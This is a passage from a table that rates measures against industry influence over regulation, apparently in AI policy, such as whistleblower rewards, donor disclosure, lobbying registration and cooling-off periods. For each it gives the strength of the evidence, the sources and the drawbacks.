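| Whistleblower protection and rewards | Moderate for fraud; untested for AI | Corporate fraud cases | Leaked secrets, false alarms |
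| Top donors named in advertisements | Weak to moderate | Experiments with small or inconsistent effects | Time taken from the group's message |
| Wider duty to register as a lobbyist | Weak to moderate | Departures from the register; revenue of unregistered staff | Burden on occasional visitors |
| Stricter supervision of regulators | Weak | A model that largely assumes the result | Harder recruitment |
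| Longer cooling-off periods | Weak, with tiny predicted effects | The same model | More avoidance through pay |
| Technical staff and safety institutes | Weak | Individual cases | Staff and access that come from industry |
| Rival lobbying | Weak | Studies of other issues; the 2026 campaigns | Dependence on company money |
| Experts' conflict statements | Mixed | An experiment in which disclosure backfired | Most experts have some tie |
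| Donor disclosure by 501(c)(4) groups | Untested, apart from the label experiments | Would reveal tens of millions of dollars in unnamed gifts | Privacy and free speech |
| Position and spending by bill | Untested | Already in use in some states | Rough estimates |
| Records of who proposed amendments | Untested | European Parliament and federal precedents | Requests move to the phone |
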